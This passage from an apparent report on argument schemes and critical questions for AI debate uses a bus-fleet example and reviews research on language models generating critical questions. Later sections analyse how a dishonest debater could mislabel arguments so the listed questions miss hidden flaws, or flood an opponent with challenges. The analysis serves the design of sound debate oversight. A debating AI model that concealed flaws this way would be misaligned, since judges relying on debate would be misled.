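    - She is personally reliable (trustworthiness).
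    - She can provide further evidence (backup evidence).
    - What she says is consistent with what other experts say (consistency).

This arrangement is easier to use in a typed debate than the flat list because it shows what each challenge does. Challenges on the first branch attack a premise, while those on the second are undercutters. The consistency question is a mixed case, because another engineer who says the buses will fail both weakens the first engineer's testimony and provides a rebuttal.

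Wagemans allows more reasons on the second branch when a case needs them. He also distinguishes professional experts from people whose expertise comes from experience. A driver who has spent three winters in one of Eastbrook's electric buses would be an expert by experience, and the opponent could reasonably ask whether the drivers agree with the engineer.

### Analogy

For the argument about Eastbrook, Walton (2012), in *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, uses this basic scheme:

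- Similarity premise: case 1 is generally similar to case 2.
- Base premise: A is true in case 1.
- Conclusion: A is true in case 2.

Case 1 is Eastbrook and case 2 is the town. The proponent has to spell out A, because "switched successfully" could mean that the buses ran on time, saved money or pleased the passengers. Suppose that A is "the whole fleet can go electric within a year without disrupting the service". The opponent then has three questions:

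1. Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the similarity? This is for finding a relevant difference.
2. Is A the right conclusion to draw about case 1? This is for checking whether the source case really shows what the proponent says it does.
3. Is there a third case that is also similar to case 1 but calls for a different conclusion? This is for finding a competing analogy.

Another version of the list, also in the 2008 compendium, has a fourth question about whether the cases are similar in the respects cited. This only checks the similarity premise, but the proponent has to name the respects to answer it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a similarity is relevant to A. For example, it is relevant that both towns have cold winters, but not that both have a Saturday market.

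The proponent can answer the second question easily. Eastbrook published its figures, and 98% of scheduled journeys ran in the first electric winter, the same as in the last diesel one.

The first question is much harder for her. Eastbrook's depot already had a grid connection that could charge a whole fleet, whereas the town would have to wait up to eighteen months for one. That matters because A is about switching within a year. She might reply that both towns have hills, cold winters and about forty buses. This is a bad answer, because adding similarities doesn't remove the difference. A good answer would be that the network operator has agreed in writing to provide a temporary supply by September that can charge all forty buses overnight.

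If she has no such agreement, the analogy may still support a narrower conclusion. Walton discusses an argument about abortion by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagined someone waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who needs the use of their kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that the person may disconnect themselves, and that a pregnant woman may likewise end her pregnancy. One objection is that the person was kidnapped, so the analogy covers only pregnancies the woman had no choice about, such as those from rape. In the same way, if the town's present supply can charge twelve buses, the Eastbrook argument might support replacing twelve next year. If a debate is scored only by whether each argument stands or falls, the score will not record this narrower conclusion.

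For the third question, suppose that the opponent brings up Highmoor, a town that cancelled one journey in ten in its first electric winter. The two sides now have to argue about which case is the better guide:

| | Eastbrook | Highmoor | The town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coldest nights | −14 °C | −16 °C | −15 °C |
| Heated batteries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full grid connection before the buses arrived | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
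| First electric winter | Normal service | One journey in ten cancelled | Unknown |

Legal researchers have built computer systems that compare cases in a similar way. Walton describes one called HYPO, which places cases on scales from helping one side to helping the other, and a later one called CATO, which uses factors that make cases alike or different. In the bus debate, the proponent would say that Highmoor's problems came from its unheated batteries. The opponent would accept this and return to the grid connection, where this town differs from both of the others. Counting matching rows wouldn't settle the debate, because one row can matter more than all the others.

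Walton's account of similarity relies on stories: two cases are similar if the same abstract sequence of events fits both. For Eastbrook, the sequence is that a town gets its depot connected, buys electric buses and runs them through the winter. The town considering the purchase would buy its buses before its depot was ready, so the sequence fails to fit at the point that matters. But whoever writes the sequence decides how much detail to include, and a proponent could leave out the depot. Meinertsen's *A Method for Evaluation of Arguments from Analogy* proposes four core questions, partly so that people can evaluate analogies without adopting a controversial theory of similarity such as Walton's.

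### Consequences

The third argument uses the simplest scheme. Walton, in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, gives it a positive and a negative form:

- Positive premise: if A is brought about, good consequences will plausibly occur.
- Positive conclusion: A should be brought about.
- Negative premise: if A is brought about, bad consequences will plausibly occur.
- Negative conclusion: A should not be brought about.

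Both forms share three questions:

1. How likely are the consequences? The opponent can use this to find an exaggerated prediction.
2. What evidence is there that A would lead to them? This is for finding a prediction without support.
3. Are there consequences of the opposite value to consider? This is for finding costs that the proponent left out, or benefits if the argument was negative.

To answer the first question, the proponent also has to say whether the consequences "will", "may" or "must" happen, which are very different claims. In an AI debate, her answer could serve as the stated confidence that Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to give.

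Suppose the diesel buses cost £2.4 million a year to fuel and maintain, and the proponent expects electric ones to cost £1.6 million. She can quite easily defend the saving as likely, because an electricity supplier has offered the council a fixed price for five years and Eastbrook's costs per kilometre fell by a similar share.

The opponent then asks about opposite effects. The town would have to borrow money for the buses and chargers and repay £600,000 a year for twelve years. If the proponent replies that the price of electricity is fixed, she has gone back to the likelihood question and hasn't addressed the loan. A good answer would be that the town saves £800,000 a year on running costs, so it comes out £200,000 a year ahead after repayments, and further ahead once it has paid off the loan.

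Aristotle knew that both sides can use this kind of argument. In his example, education makes people wise, which is a reason to be educated, but it also makes others envy them, which is a reason not to be. The opposite-effects question prompts a debater to make the same argument in reverse. It does not help anyone compare the good and bad effects, which is easy when both are measured in pounds but much harder when the bad effect is passengers waiting in the cold.

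The list also has a serious gap, because none of the three questions is about alternatives. Suppose replacing only the twenty oldest buses would bring most of the saving for half the loan. The proponent's prediction would still be correct, well supported and positive on balance, but it would be a poor reason to replace all forty.

### The longer list for practical reasoning

An opponent could raise that objection if the argument were labelled practical reasoning, which Walton links closely to argument from consequences. In its simple form, the proponent has a goal, the action is a means to it, and so she ought to take that action. Walton's five critical questions for it cover conflicting goals, alternative actions, which action is most efficient, whether the action is possible, and its other consequences.

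In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) expanded an older list of Walton's from four questions to sixteen, mainly because "goal" can mean several things. In their example, someone in Liverpool plans to take the 1.30 train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is moving to Australia. The alternatives to the train depend on the aim. If the aim is to be in London on time, they might drive. If it is to see the friend, the two could meet at Heathrow Airport. If it is to be a good friend, a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

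They therefore split a goal into the new circumstances an action produces, the goal those circumstances achieve and the value the goal serves. Under their scheme, we should take an action in the present circumstances because it would bring about new circumstances that would achieve a goal and so promote a value. The question about alternatives became three, and the questions about other goals and side effects became two each. The question about whether the action is possible did not change. They then added eight questions that check the steps of the argument, for a total of sixteen.

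Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* lists these sixteen questions and a seventeenth that they added in 2007. To apply them to the buses, suppose the council wants an electric fleet with lower running costs so that it can freeze fares, and the value is affordable travel.

| | What the opponent asks about | In the bus debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Whether the present circumstances are as described | Do the diesel buses really cost £2.4 million a year to run? |
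| 2 | Whether the action would have the stated consequences | Would the electric fleet cost £1.6 million? |
| 3 | Whether those consequences would achieve the goal | Would the saving be enough to freeze fares? |
| 4 | Whether the goal would serve the value | Would frozen fares help people who can't afford the bus now? |
| 5 | Other ways to get the same consequences | Could a private operator supply the same fleet? |
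| 6 | Other ways to achieve the same goal | Could parking charges pay for the fare freeze? |
| 7 | Other ways to promote the same value | Would free passes for poorer residents do more? |
| 8 | Side effects that harm the same value | Would loan repayments push fares up later? |
| 9 | Side effects that harm another value | Would the service become less reliable? |
| 10 | Whether the action promotes another value | Would the switch also make the air cleaner? |
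| 11 | Whether the action rules out another one that promotes a different value | Would it use up the money for a safer night service? |
| 12 | Whether the described circumstances are possible | Could forty buses cover the distance in the accounts? |
| 13 | Whether the action is possible | Can a manufacturer build forty buses in time? |
| 14 | Whether the described consequences are possible | Could any electric fleet run that far for £1.6 million? |
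| 15 | Whether the goal is achievable | Does the council have the power to freeze fares? |
| 16 | Whether the value is legitimate | Should the council be subsidising travel at all? |
| 17 | Whether other people could change the outcome | Might the manufacturer deliver late? |

The best additions are the questions about alternatives, and question 17, which covers plans that only work if other people cooperate. Question 10 is odd as a challenge because cleaner air would give the proponent another reason to buy the buses.

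Some of the questions also overlap. Impossible circumstances cannot be the real ones, so any argument that fails question 12 also fails question 1. Atkinson and Bench-Capon can separate the two because their formal model has a set of possible states and a set of actions that lead from one to another. Question 1 is about whether the described state is the actual starting point, and question 12 is about whether the model contains that state at all. The distinction is useful to a programmer, but a human judge would probably treat the two as one objection about the accounts.

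When a critical question involves values, its success can depend on the audience. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's system, an attack fails if the audience prefers the value behind the attacked argument to the value behind the attack. In their example, Sarah can't afford both a new car and a holiday. If she prefers the holiday, she can ignore the objection that it would stop her from buying the car. Factual arguments serve the value of truth, which every audience has to rank first, so that nobody can dismiss a fact just because they dislike it.

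Two judges could therefore agree on every fact about the buses and still reach different verdicts on question 9, because one cares more about fares and the other about reliability. A designer who wants uniform verdicts would have to rank the values before the debate, and the judges would then apply the designer's values instead of their own.

### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

The wording of a question also affects how much a judge learns from the answer. In a 2021 article listed on PhilArchive, Michael Baumtrog argues that critical questions should help people evaluate reasoning on a scale instead of passing or failing it. He wants each question to be open-ended and tied to a single premise. He says this clearly separates raising a relevant consideration from scrutinising it.

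The backup question shows why this is attractive. If the opponent asks the yes-or-no question of whether the engineer's statement is based on evidence, the proponent can answer that she tested two electric buses last winter, and the matter ends there. If the opponent instead asks what evidence there is for a range of 160 km at −15 °C, the proponent has to say that the temperature never fell below −6 °C during the test, so the engineer extrapolated. A judge could fairly call this moderate evidence. The extrapolation also weakens the proponent's earlier good answer to the opinion question, which relied on the same figure.

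Wagemans's complaint counts against Baumtrog's open questions. He disliked the expertise and opinion questions because nobody can say when an answer to them is satisfactory, and open questions would make this problem more common. They also let a proponent give longer answers, which a fluent AI debater could fill with accurate but irrelevant detail. Open questions still seem better for drawing out information, as long as the opponent then has to turn the answer into a definite claim, such as "the figure for −15 °C comes from a test that was at least nine degrees warmer". The judge can decide whether that claim is true and how much it weakens the premise.

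There is also a logical reason for requiring a definite claim. Wyner argues in *Questions, Arguments, and Natural Language Semantics* that a question can't attack an argument, because a question is neither true nor false and so can't contradict anything. "Is the engineer reliable?" divides the possibilities into those where she is reliable and those where she isn't, while the answer "she isn't" can contradict a premise.

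Wyner also concludes that a separate list of yes-or-no questions is redundant if every premise of a scheme is written out, because anyone can produce the questions by asking whether each premise is true. He is right, but few people who quote an engineer also state the premises that she is honest and that her colleagues agree with her. A list of questions is an easy way to remember to check them.

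### Overlap within a list

Becker, in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, agrees that most critical questions are unstated premises and that debaters are still better off memorising them, since working out the premises takes too long in the middle of an argument. But he thinks the lists need tidying. Some questions apply general rules for rational discussion, such as clarifying vague terms. Others check the premises, as one should for any argument. Only the rest are specific to one scheme.

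Some of his sorting is questionable. He first gives "How credible is the expert?" as an example of a question specific to one scheme, but later treats it as a case of the general rule to evaluate sources. He also puts the consistency question under clarifying vague expressions, although the engineers can disagree even when everyone's meaning is clear. The basic idea still works well for a debate. The rules can state once that an opponent may always ask what a term means and whether a premise is true, which shortens the list for each scheme.

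Hernández (2023), in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, goes further and argues that linking critical questions to schemes at all has been bad for research on schemes. Becker's shorter lists would be a compromise, since they keep only the questions for which the scheme label makes a difference, such as whether a third town is a better comparison.

Overlapping questions can also distort the score. The likelihood and evidence questions about running costs are nearly the same, because the proponent would answer both with the fixed electricity price and Eastbrook's accounts. If she had neither, she would fail both questions, and a judge who counted failures would penalise her twice for one weakness. Merging them into "What evidence shows how likely this is?" would be better.

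Merging the expertise and field questions, as Wagemans did, is riskier. Suppose the engineer spent nearly all of her thirty years on diesel engines. If the opponent asks whether she is an expert in the relevant field, the proponent could mention the thirty years and sound convincing. If the opponent asks separately what she knows about batteries in cold weather, the proponent could cite only last winter's test of two buses.

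## Having language models write the challenges

Language models can turn a scheme's generic questions into challenges to a particular argument, and can do this for every node in a debate with little effort. In 2025, about two-thirds of the questions from the best published system were useful. That system worked best when it wrote some of its questions from the schemes and some without them. Models were much better at writing useful questions than at picking them out of a list.

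### From a generic question to a challenge

Suppose the opponent in the bus debate wants to challenge the engineer's testimony. The model starts with a question such as "Is E an expert in the field that A is in?" and works through four steps:

1. Fill the slots. E is the engineer, and A is the statement that the buses will cope in winter. The field is how batteries perform in the cold, which the model has to work out because the proponent never named it.
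2. Restate the question in the argument's own terms. Plain substitution gives "Is the engineer an expert in the field that the buses coping in winter is in?", which nobody would say. "What does the engineer know about batteries in cold weather?" is better.
3. Discard what doesn't apply. The engineer has no ties to a bus manufacturer, so the model can drop the question about bias.
4. Rank the rest. The opinion question should come first, because the engineer's figure was for milder weather than the town gets.

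The third step needs care if the debate also scores the answers. In the format Chang and Chang propose, part of an argument's score is the fraction of applicable critical questions answered, so whoever decides which questions apply can change the score.

In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) did the first two steps by hand for 60 arguments from US election debates and the BBC programme *The Moral Maze*. Two annotators filled the slots and agreed closely on the contents (an agreement score of 0.88). They dropped nine arguments because neither could see how the argument fitted the scheme earlier researchers had given it. Of the resulting questions, 39% needed editing, mostly for grammar, and ten made no sense. A current language model would get the grammar right, but it might well have filled in the templates for the nine dropped arguments anyway.

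### Template questions and free questions

This left 129 template questions about 51 arguments. Calvo Figueras and Agerri then gave the same passages to two small models of the time, Llama 2 and Zephyr, and asked for critical questions without mentioning any schemes. The models wrote 495. Only 137 of them, or 28%, were both relevant to the passage and able to weaken one of its arguments. Some of those challenged several arguments, and counting them once for each argument gives 207:

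| What the question is about | From templates | From models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 31 | 55 |
| Link between premises and conclusion | 35 | 43 |
| Consequences | 14 | 35 |
| Definition of a term | 0 | 34 |
| Exceptions | 23 | 7 |
| The source | 14 | 6 |
| Alternatives | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 6 | 20 |

Only 52 of the models' 207 good questions matched a template question in meaning, so a debate that allowed only template questions would exclude the other 155. The models often asked what a term meant, which none of the template questions covered. But they rarely asked about exceptions. Only 3% of their questions did so, compared with 18% of the template questions. This is a serious weakness in an opponent, because a question about an exception usually points to an undercutter.

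The models' irrelevant questions had a few common faults. Of the 495, 66 were so generic that they would fit any argument, such as asking what assumptions it makes. Another 50 introduced a topic the speaker hadn't mentioned, and 46 criticised a position the speaker didn't hold. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt lowered the share of relevant questions. Zephyr's fell from 68% to 29%, mainly because it began to write generic questions.

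### Rating a question as useful, unhelpful or invalid

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, built a much larger test from 220 passages, taken from spoken debates, Reddit and an online forum about airline rules. It has 4,976 questions, some from Walton's templates and some by the model Llama 3. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels:

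- Useful: the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage.
- Unhelpful: the question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
- Invalid: the question can't challenge any of the arguments, because it reasons badly, has nothing to do with the passage, introduces a new concept, is too general, or isn't critical (for example, it only tests reading comprehension).

In one passage, a speaker on *The Moral Maze* said that money did not flow into industry because a form of capitalism wasn't generating "sufficient surpluses" in the developed world. A useful question was how one would define and measure sufficient surpluses. The question of how the speaker defined the developed world was unhelpful, because little in the argument depended on it. The question of whether the argument supported socialist policies was invalid, because the speaker hadn't mentioned them.

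Raters found these distinctions hard. Calvo Figueras and Agerri report that agreement between two raters (kappa) was only 0.19 and 0.26 in the first two trial rounds. It rose to 0.54 in the third, when the raters had to give a reason for every question they rejected. The definitions had also improved by then, so the new rule may not explain all of the increase, but it would be easy to try with debate judges.

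The ban on new concepts makes sense for testing a single passage, but it would be a bad rule for a debate. The best question about Eastbrook was whether its depot already had a grid connection. These raters might have called that question invalid because the proponent hadn't mentioned depots.

Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. To score a new question, software or another model looked for a question with the same meaning among those already rated and copied its label. Averaged across three ways of matching, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of useful questions, 56.7%, and a small DeepSeek model had the lowest, 41.8%. Questions without a match counted as failures, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

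Claude's questions were also among the most repetitive. It mostly asked what evidence supported a claim, but it chose the claims well. The scoring doesn't penalise repetition, because each question counts separately. In a debate, an opponent who asked for evidence at every node would make many reasonable premise attacks but might never raise an undercutter.

### The 2025 competition

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same 34 passages. Thirteen teams each submitted three questions per passage. The winner was a team from ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain, and 67.6% of its questions were useful. The figures were 52.9% and 44.1% for two models with a plain prompt, and 38.2% for the lowest team.

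Each team was scored on only 102 questions. The winner had 69 useful ones and the runner-up, COGNAC, had 64, a gap that could easily be luck. The fourth-place team, DayDreamer, ran the same system twice, and automatic scoring counted 57 useful questions in the first run and 51 in the second.

The automatic scoring had put COGNAC first and given ELLIS Alicante only 50.0. The organisers then checked the unmatched questions by hand and found that 18 more of ELLIS Alicante's were useful. The *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, run by HiTZ, the Basque research centre behind the benchmark, still counts unmatched questions as invalid, though it now has about 70 rated questions per passage to compare them with. A debate that checked challenges against a stored list would also reject useful challenges that matched nothing on the list.

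Several teams found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. ELLIS Alicante's three entries used the same prompts, but the share of questions automatically scored as useful was 36.3% with two small open-weight models and 50.0% with GPT-4o in both roles. Larger models didn't always improve the results much, though, and several teams thought the gains didn't justify the extra computation.

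Some mistakes from the 2024 study appeared again. In one passage, the moderator Lester Holt pressed Donald Trump and accused him of lying for years. Many systems wrote further questions for Trump when they should have challenged Holt. In another, Hillary Clinton discussed a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. An opponent in an AI debate could usually read the whole exchange, which should prevent at least the second mistake.

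### ELLIS Alicante's questioner and judge

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which uses two models, a "questioner" and a "judge". The judge only selects questions and doesn't decide a debate.

1. The questioner receives the passage, a definition of critical questions, and the schemes that human annotators had already found there, with their definitions and question templates.
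2. It writes four questions using the schemes and four without them.
3. The judge reads the passage and all eight questions, and picks the best three. If several questions make the same point, its prompt tells it to treat the point as important and keep the most relevant version.

Favero and colleagues tested schemes with small open-weight models. Without schemes, 57.7% of the selected questions were useful, compared with 56.5% when the prompt included all of a passage's schemes and 51.6% when each scheme had a separate prompt. Schemes helped only when questions written with them were merged with questions written without them, which raised the figure to 62.4%. The judge may also have had more questions to choose from in the merged list, but asking for more questions per prompt didn't help in a separate test.

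The judge chose 81% of its questions from those written with schemes, but this is not strong evidence for schemes. Before selection, those questions were no more useful than the others (53.4% against 54.7%). The judge's prompt also described the schemes, so the judge may have favoured questions that resembled the templates.

Selection was the weakest part of the system. Choosing three of the eight questions at random gave 55.9% useful questions, the judge's choices gave 59.3%, and perfect choices would have given 93.5%. The questioner had nearly always written three good questions, but the judge often didn't pick them. Models were no better at judging questions in the benchmark study, where their labels of useful, unhelpful or invalid agreed with people's at a kappa below 0.1. In the competition, the TriLLaMa team had two models debate a question's usefulness in front of a third, which worked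 worse than asking a single model. According to Calvo Figueras and colleagues, the debating models lost track of their positions.

Newer models are probably better at selecting questions. Until someone has checked, the opponent should get the full list, since they have a reason to choose well and eight questions don't take long to read.

### DayDreamer's scheme completion

The DayDreamer system, by Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025), in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, relies much more on the schemes:

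1. A model receives the passage, the names of its schemes and their definitions from Walton's catalogue. It writes out each argument's premises and conclusion in the form the scheme requires.
2. It receives the standard critical questions for those schemes and turns them into questions about the arguments it has just written out. If there are too few, it writes three more without a template.
3. In a fresh conversation, so that its earlier reasoning can't influence the choice, the model sees only the passage and the questions, and picks the three most helpful.

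This is close to what a typed debate would do, and the first step would be useful on its own because it gives the judge an explicit argument to check. But on the public practice passages, the added structure made little difference to the share of useful questions, which was 72.2% for the final version of DayDreamer and 72.0% when the same model was simply asked for critical questions. DayDreamer produced fewer unhelpful and invalid questions (11.7% against 17.7%) but more that matched nothing in the stored list (16.1% against 10.2%), and those could be good or bad. Zhou and colleagues point out that language models had written about three-quarters of the stored questions, which probably favours the plain prompt.

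The team's most useful finding concerned four labels in the data, such as "ERPracticalReasoning", that aren't in Walton's catalogue. The team assumed that these labels meant the ordinary schemes and used those templates, which led to most of the system's invalid questions. When they gave the model no template for these labels, the share of useful questions rose from 68.3% to 72.2%. A doubtful template was worse than none, so a labeller in a debate should be able to answer "not sure".

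### More useful but less varied

The organisers concluded that schemes make questions more useful but less varied. Three of the top four teams reported that schemes had helped. To measure variety, the organisers compressed each team's questions, since repetitive text shrinks more, and counted repeated phrases. COGNAC and DayDreamer had the least varied questions. Another team, Webis, left out scheme descriptions and templates after finding that they made its questions rigid.

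The evidence that schemes make questions less varied is stronger than the evidence that they make them more useful. The teams differed in their models, examples and selection methods as well as in their use of schemes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of schemes. The two teams whose own tests are described above found little or no gain from schemes alone. The team Nompt is an exception on variety, since it began by extracting schemes and still had the most varied questions of all, though it also had the lowest score.

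For a debate, it makes sense to generate questions both with and without templates, as ELLIS Alicante did. With the templates, the opponent would remember to look for exceptions and problems with sources, and the free questions would cover vague terms and anything else the templates omit.

### What newer models do

The benchmark scores above are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so a debate could probably achieve much better results now, though it is hard to say how much better. *CRITICS* (Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026), a plan for science-teaching tools, still describes the automatic generation of critical questions as "a largely unexplored task".

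*Assessing Cognitive Alignment between Large Language Models and Humans* (Pothong, Reisert and colleagues, March 2026) compared models from the GPT-4 and GPT-5 series with human experts. The experts and models each wrote up to five priority questions about each of 20 short arguments. Compared with the experts' questions, GPT-5's were more often about vague terms (30% against 18%) and doubtful causes (22% against 15%), and less often about missing evidence (10% against 16%).

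Pothong and colleagues emphasise that the models neglected bias and other people's perspectives, but those gaps were only one or two percentage points, or a couple of questions. GPT-4's ratings of the arguments are more worrying for a debate. It rated the reasoning as strong in 94% of them, while the experts did so in 70%. It also never mentioned a lack of expertise as a reason to doubt an argument, which the experts often did. A list that includes the expertise question would help a debate opponent that misses this objection.

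Developers are already reusing the questioner and judge. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes MAIKE, a chatbot that helps students revise essays. One of its question writers looks for weak parts of the argument and has to quote them. Three others look at the whole essay's logic, persuasiveness and treatment of opposing views. The judge then picks one question using an ordered list of criteria. The first is whether the question addresses a weakness the system has already found, and the second is whether the student can answer it without outside research. A debate should drop the second criterion, since a good challenge often forces the proponent to find evidence. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, models instead answer critical questions about their own moral verdicts.

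### Scheme labels as a guide to writing speeches

*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses scheme labels to help a model write debate speeches. In a database of 1,000 Chinese-language tournament debates, a model labelled each speech with whichever of seven schemes the speech used: example, expert opinion, good consequences, bad consequences, cause, analogy and values. The model then rated each use as poor, general, good or excellent, partly by whether the speech dealt with the scheme's critical questions.

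To write a new speech, R-Debater goes through these steps:

1. It restates the opponent's speeches as simple claims, such as "A causes B", and lists contradictions and unsupported assumptions.
2. It finds past speeches on similar points and averages their ratings for each scheme, from 1 for poor to 4 for excellent, with 0 if a speech doesn't use the scheme. It keeps the schemes that average above 2 and uses the speeches containing them as examples.
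3. It writes a draft and checks whether the draft stays on its own side, is relevant to the debate and uses the schemes properly. It rewrites the draft until it passes.

In one debate, the opponent argued that young workers who question company culture only cause disorder. R-Debater generated the objection that questioning need not lead to disorder. It retrieved a past speech about a technology company that had improved through employee feedback, and based its reply on that case. The speech was rated "excellent" for its example and "good" for its causal argument.

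The averaging rule favours common schemes. A scheme has to appear in more than half of the retrieved speeches to average above 2, even if every use of it is excellent. If only one earlier debater used an analogy, analogy would drop off the list, however good that analogy was.

The model's scheme labels agreed with experts' labels at a kappa of about 0.72. This is far more encouraging than the older models' scores on assigning schemes, but the tasks aren't directly comparable because a speech could have several labels here.

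Removing the scheme component cut R-Debater's overall score for speech quality from 0.831 to 0.528, a much larger drop than removing any other part. But GPT-4o with no schemes and no database scored 0.641 in the main experiment. The removal test used the smaller GPT-4o mini, which may explain some of the difference, but losing the labels alone is unlikely to make a system worse than a model with no help. More likely, the removal also disrupted the choice of examples, which depends on the scheme ratings. The score also counts emotional appeal and good arrangement, so even a real gain would show that schemes help a model write persuasive speeches, which could help a debater on the wrong side just as much.

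## Deciding which challenges are legitimate

The safest rule is probably to admit any challenge, whether or not it is one of the scheme's critical questions, as long as the opponent says which part of the argument it attacks. The critical questions then help opponents find challenges. Allowing only the listed questions would keep out many irrelevant objections, but the lists have large gaps, and a dishonest proponent could exploit them by labelling an argument with a scheme whose questions miss its weakness.

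A designer has four main options for a typed node:

- Closed list: the opponent may ask only the scheme's own critical questions.
- List plus general challenges: the opponent may also argue that a premise is false, that the inference fails in this case or that the conclusion is false.
- Pinpoint rule: the opponent may raise anything, but has to show which part of the argument it attacks.
- Advice only: the opponent may raise anything, and the list is just a source of ideas.

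### Only the listed questions

A closed list of critical questions keeps out changes of subject and vague complaints such as "you're making a lot of assumptions". Both sides know in advance what they may have to answer, and judges can practise on the same few questions. Hansen (2010), in *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic*, expects good critical questions to bring assessors closer to agreement, but warns that they could agree and still be wrong.

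A closed list of Walton's questions would exclude many challenges. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, sorted the questions in the 2008 compendium by type. By his count, 81 of the 168 are about whether a premise is true or justified, 64 point to undercutters and only three point to rebuttals. A closed list would exclude nearly every rebuttal in the narrow sense, including the map at the station. Lumer also found that 49 of the 104 schemes, counting subtypes, have no critical questions, so a closed list would allow no challenge to them.

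Some gaps are hard to justify. Lumer points out that the list for position to know has no question about other sources, although the list for expert opinion has one about whether other experts agree, so if a second local says the city hall is to the south, the opponent can't mention it.

A dishonest proponent could use this in the bus debate. The engineer tested two electric buses, so the proponent can plausibly label her statement an argument from position to know. The opponent then can't ask the questions about other experts and backup evidence, though the proponent hasn't said anything false.

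A dishonest opponent can also abuse a closed list by asking every question on it. The six questions about the engineer take a few seconds to write out, but each needs a paragraph to answer properly. If each side has ten turns and can answer one question per turn, answering all six leaves the proponent four turns for the rest of the case. The closed list doesn't prevent this, because all six questions are admissible. A limit of two challenges per node would prevent it and would also make the opponent choose the strongest ones.

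Godden and Walton mention a case where an honest opponent shouldn't use the list of critical questions at all. If she has a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion, it makes sense for her to go straight to it, which she couldn't do if the rules allowed only the listed questions.

### How many decisive flaws a closed list bars

An invented example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that labels are right 80% of the time. When the label is right, the decisive flaw in a bad argument is on the list in 90% of cases. When the label is wrong, the flaw happens to be on the list in 50% of cases. The share of decisive flaws that the opponent can raise is then:

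0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

So a closed list excludes the other 18%. Wrong labels account for ten of those 18 points, although only one node in five is mislabeled.

Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Labels right | Flaw listed if label is right | Flaw listed if label is wrong | Decisive flaws barred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | – | 10% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
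| 60% | 90% | 50% | 26% |
| 80% | 70% | 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Even with perfect labelling, 10% of the flaws can't be challenged, because the lists of questions are incomplete. The last two rows are for a proponent who mislabels arguments on purpose. She will pick labels whose questions don't mention the flaws she wants to hide, so the 50% in the original example is too generous. If she succeeds on half of the flawed nodes, the closed list protects half of her decisive flaws.

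A closed list could still be worth having if it made the judge's work much easier. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of the decisive flaws that an opponent raises from a list. With the original figures, she would catch 0.82 × 0.95, or about 78%, of all decisive flaws. An open rule would do better if she recognised more than 78% of them among the extra objections. This comparison leaves out cases where a bad objection leads the judge to reject a good argument, which would probably be more common under an open rule.

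### Adding three general challenges

The simplest fix is to allow the three general challenges against every node. The map at the station and the second local are then admissible. Wrong labels also do much less harm, since an opponent can raise a flaw that isn't on the list as a general challenge.

This rule still keeps out remarks about the other debater and points that wouldn't affect the argument even if true. But it wrongly bars two useful kinds of challenge, one of which is a request for clarification. An opponent who asks what "switched successfully" means isn't denying anything, but she may need the answer before she can choose a challenge. The rules could allow such requests separately.

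The other is an objection to how several arguments fit together. In the bus debate, Eastbrook's experience supports both the analogy and the forecast of running costs. A judge might count these as two independent reasons, even though an unusual feature of Eastbrook could undermine both. The opponent can't make this point by attacking either argument alone.

A challenger could abuse general challenges by writing "the inference fails here" under every node and waiting for the proponent to defend them all. Requiring a reason with each general challenge would stop the laziest version of this.

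### A general list that aims to be complete

In 2020 the philosophers Shiyang Yu and Frank Zenker worked out the general challenges in much more detail. They started from Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which data support a claim through a general rule called a warrant. In Toulmin's example, Petersen is a Swede, and a Swede is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic, so Petersen is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Yu and Zenker found five things a critic could argue against and reduced them to three: the premises, the inference and the conclusion. They argue that a list of challenges covering all three is complete.

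Their list has seven questions in a fixed order. Here is how it might go for Petersen, with some invented facts about him:

| Question | Result | Petersen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Is the stated reason correct? | No or unclear: the argument fails | Yes, he has a Swedish passport |
| 2. What category does the argument put its subject in? | Unclear: it fails | Swedes |
| 3. What is the link between the reason and the conclusion? | Unclear: it fails | Swedes are rarely Roman Catholics |
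| 4. Does the link hold necessarily? | Yes: the argument succeeds | No, some Swedes are Roman Catholics |
| 5. Is the subject an exception? | Yes: it fails. No: it succeeds | Unclear, because nobody knows where his family came from |
| 6. Is there any more relevant evidence? | Unclear: it fails. Yes: add it and return to question 1 | No |
| 7. Are there other arguments against the conclusion? | No: it succeeds. Yes: weigh both sides | Yes, a Catholic parish lists him as a member |

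If no result in the middle column applies, the evaluator moves on to the next question. The order is sensible at the start, because nobody has to discuss exceptions if Petersen turns out to be Norwegian. It is also right to stop at question 4 when the link holds necessarily and the reason is correct, because the conclusion must then be true.

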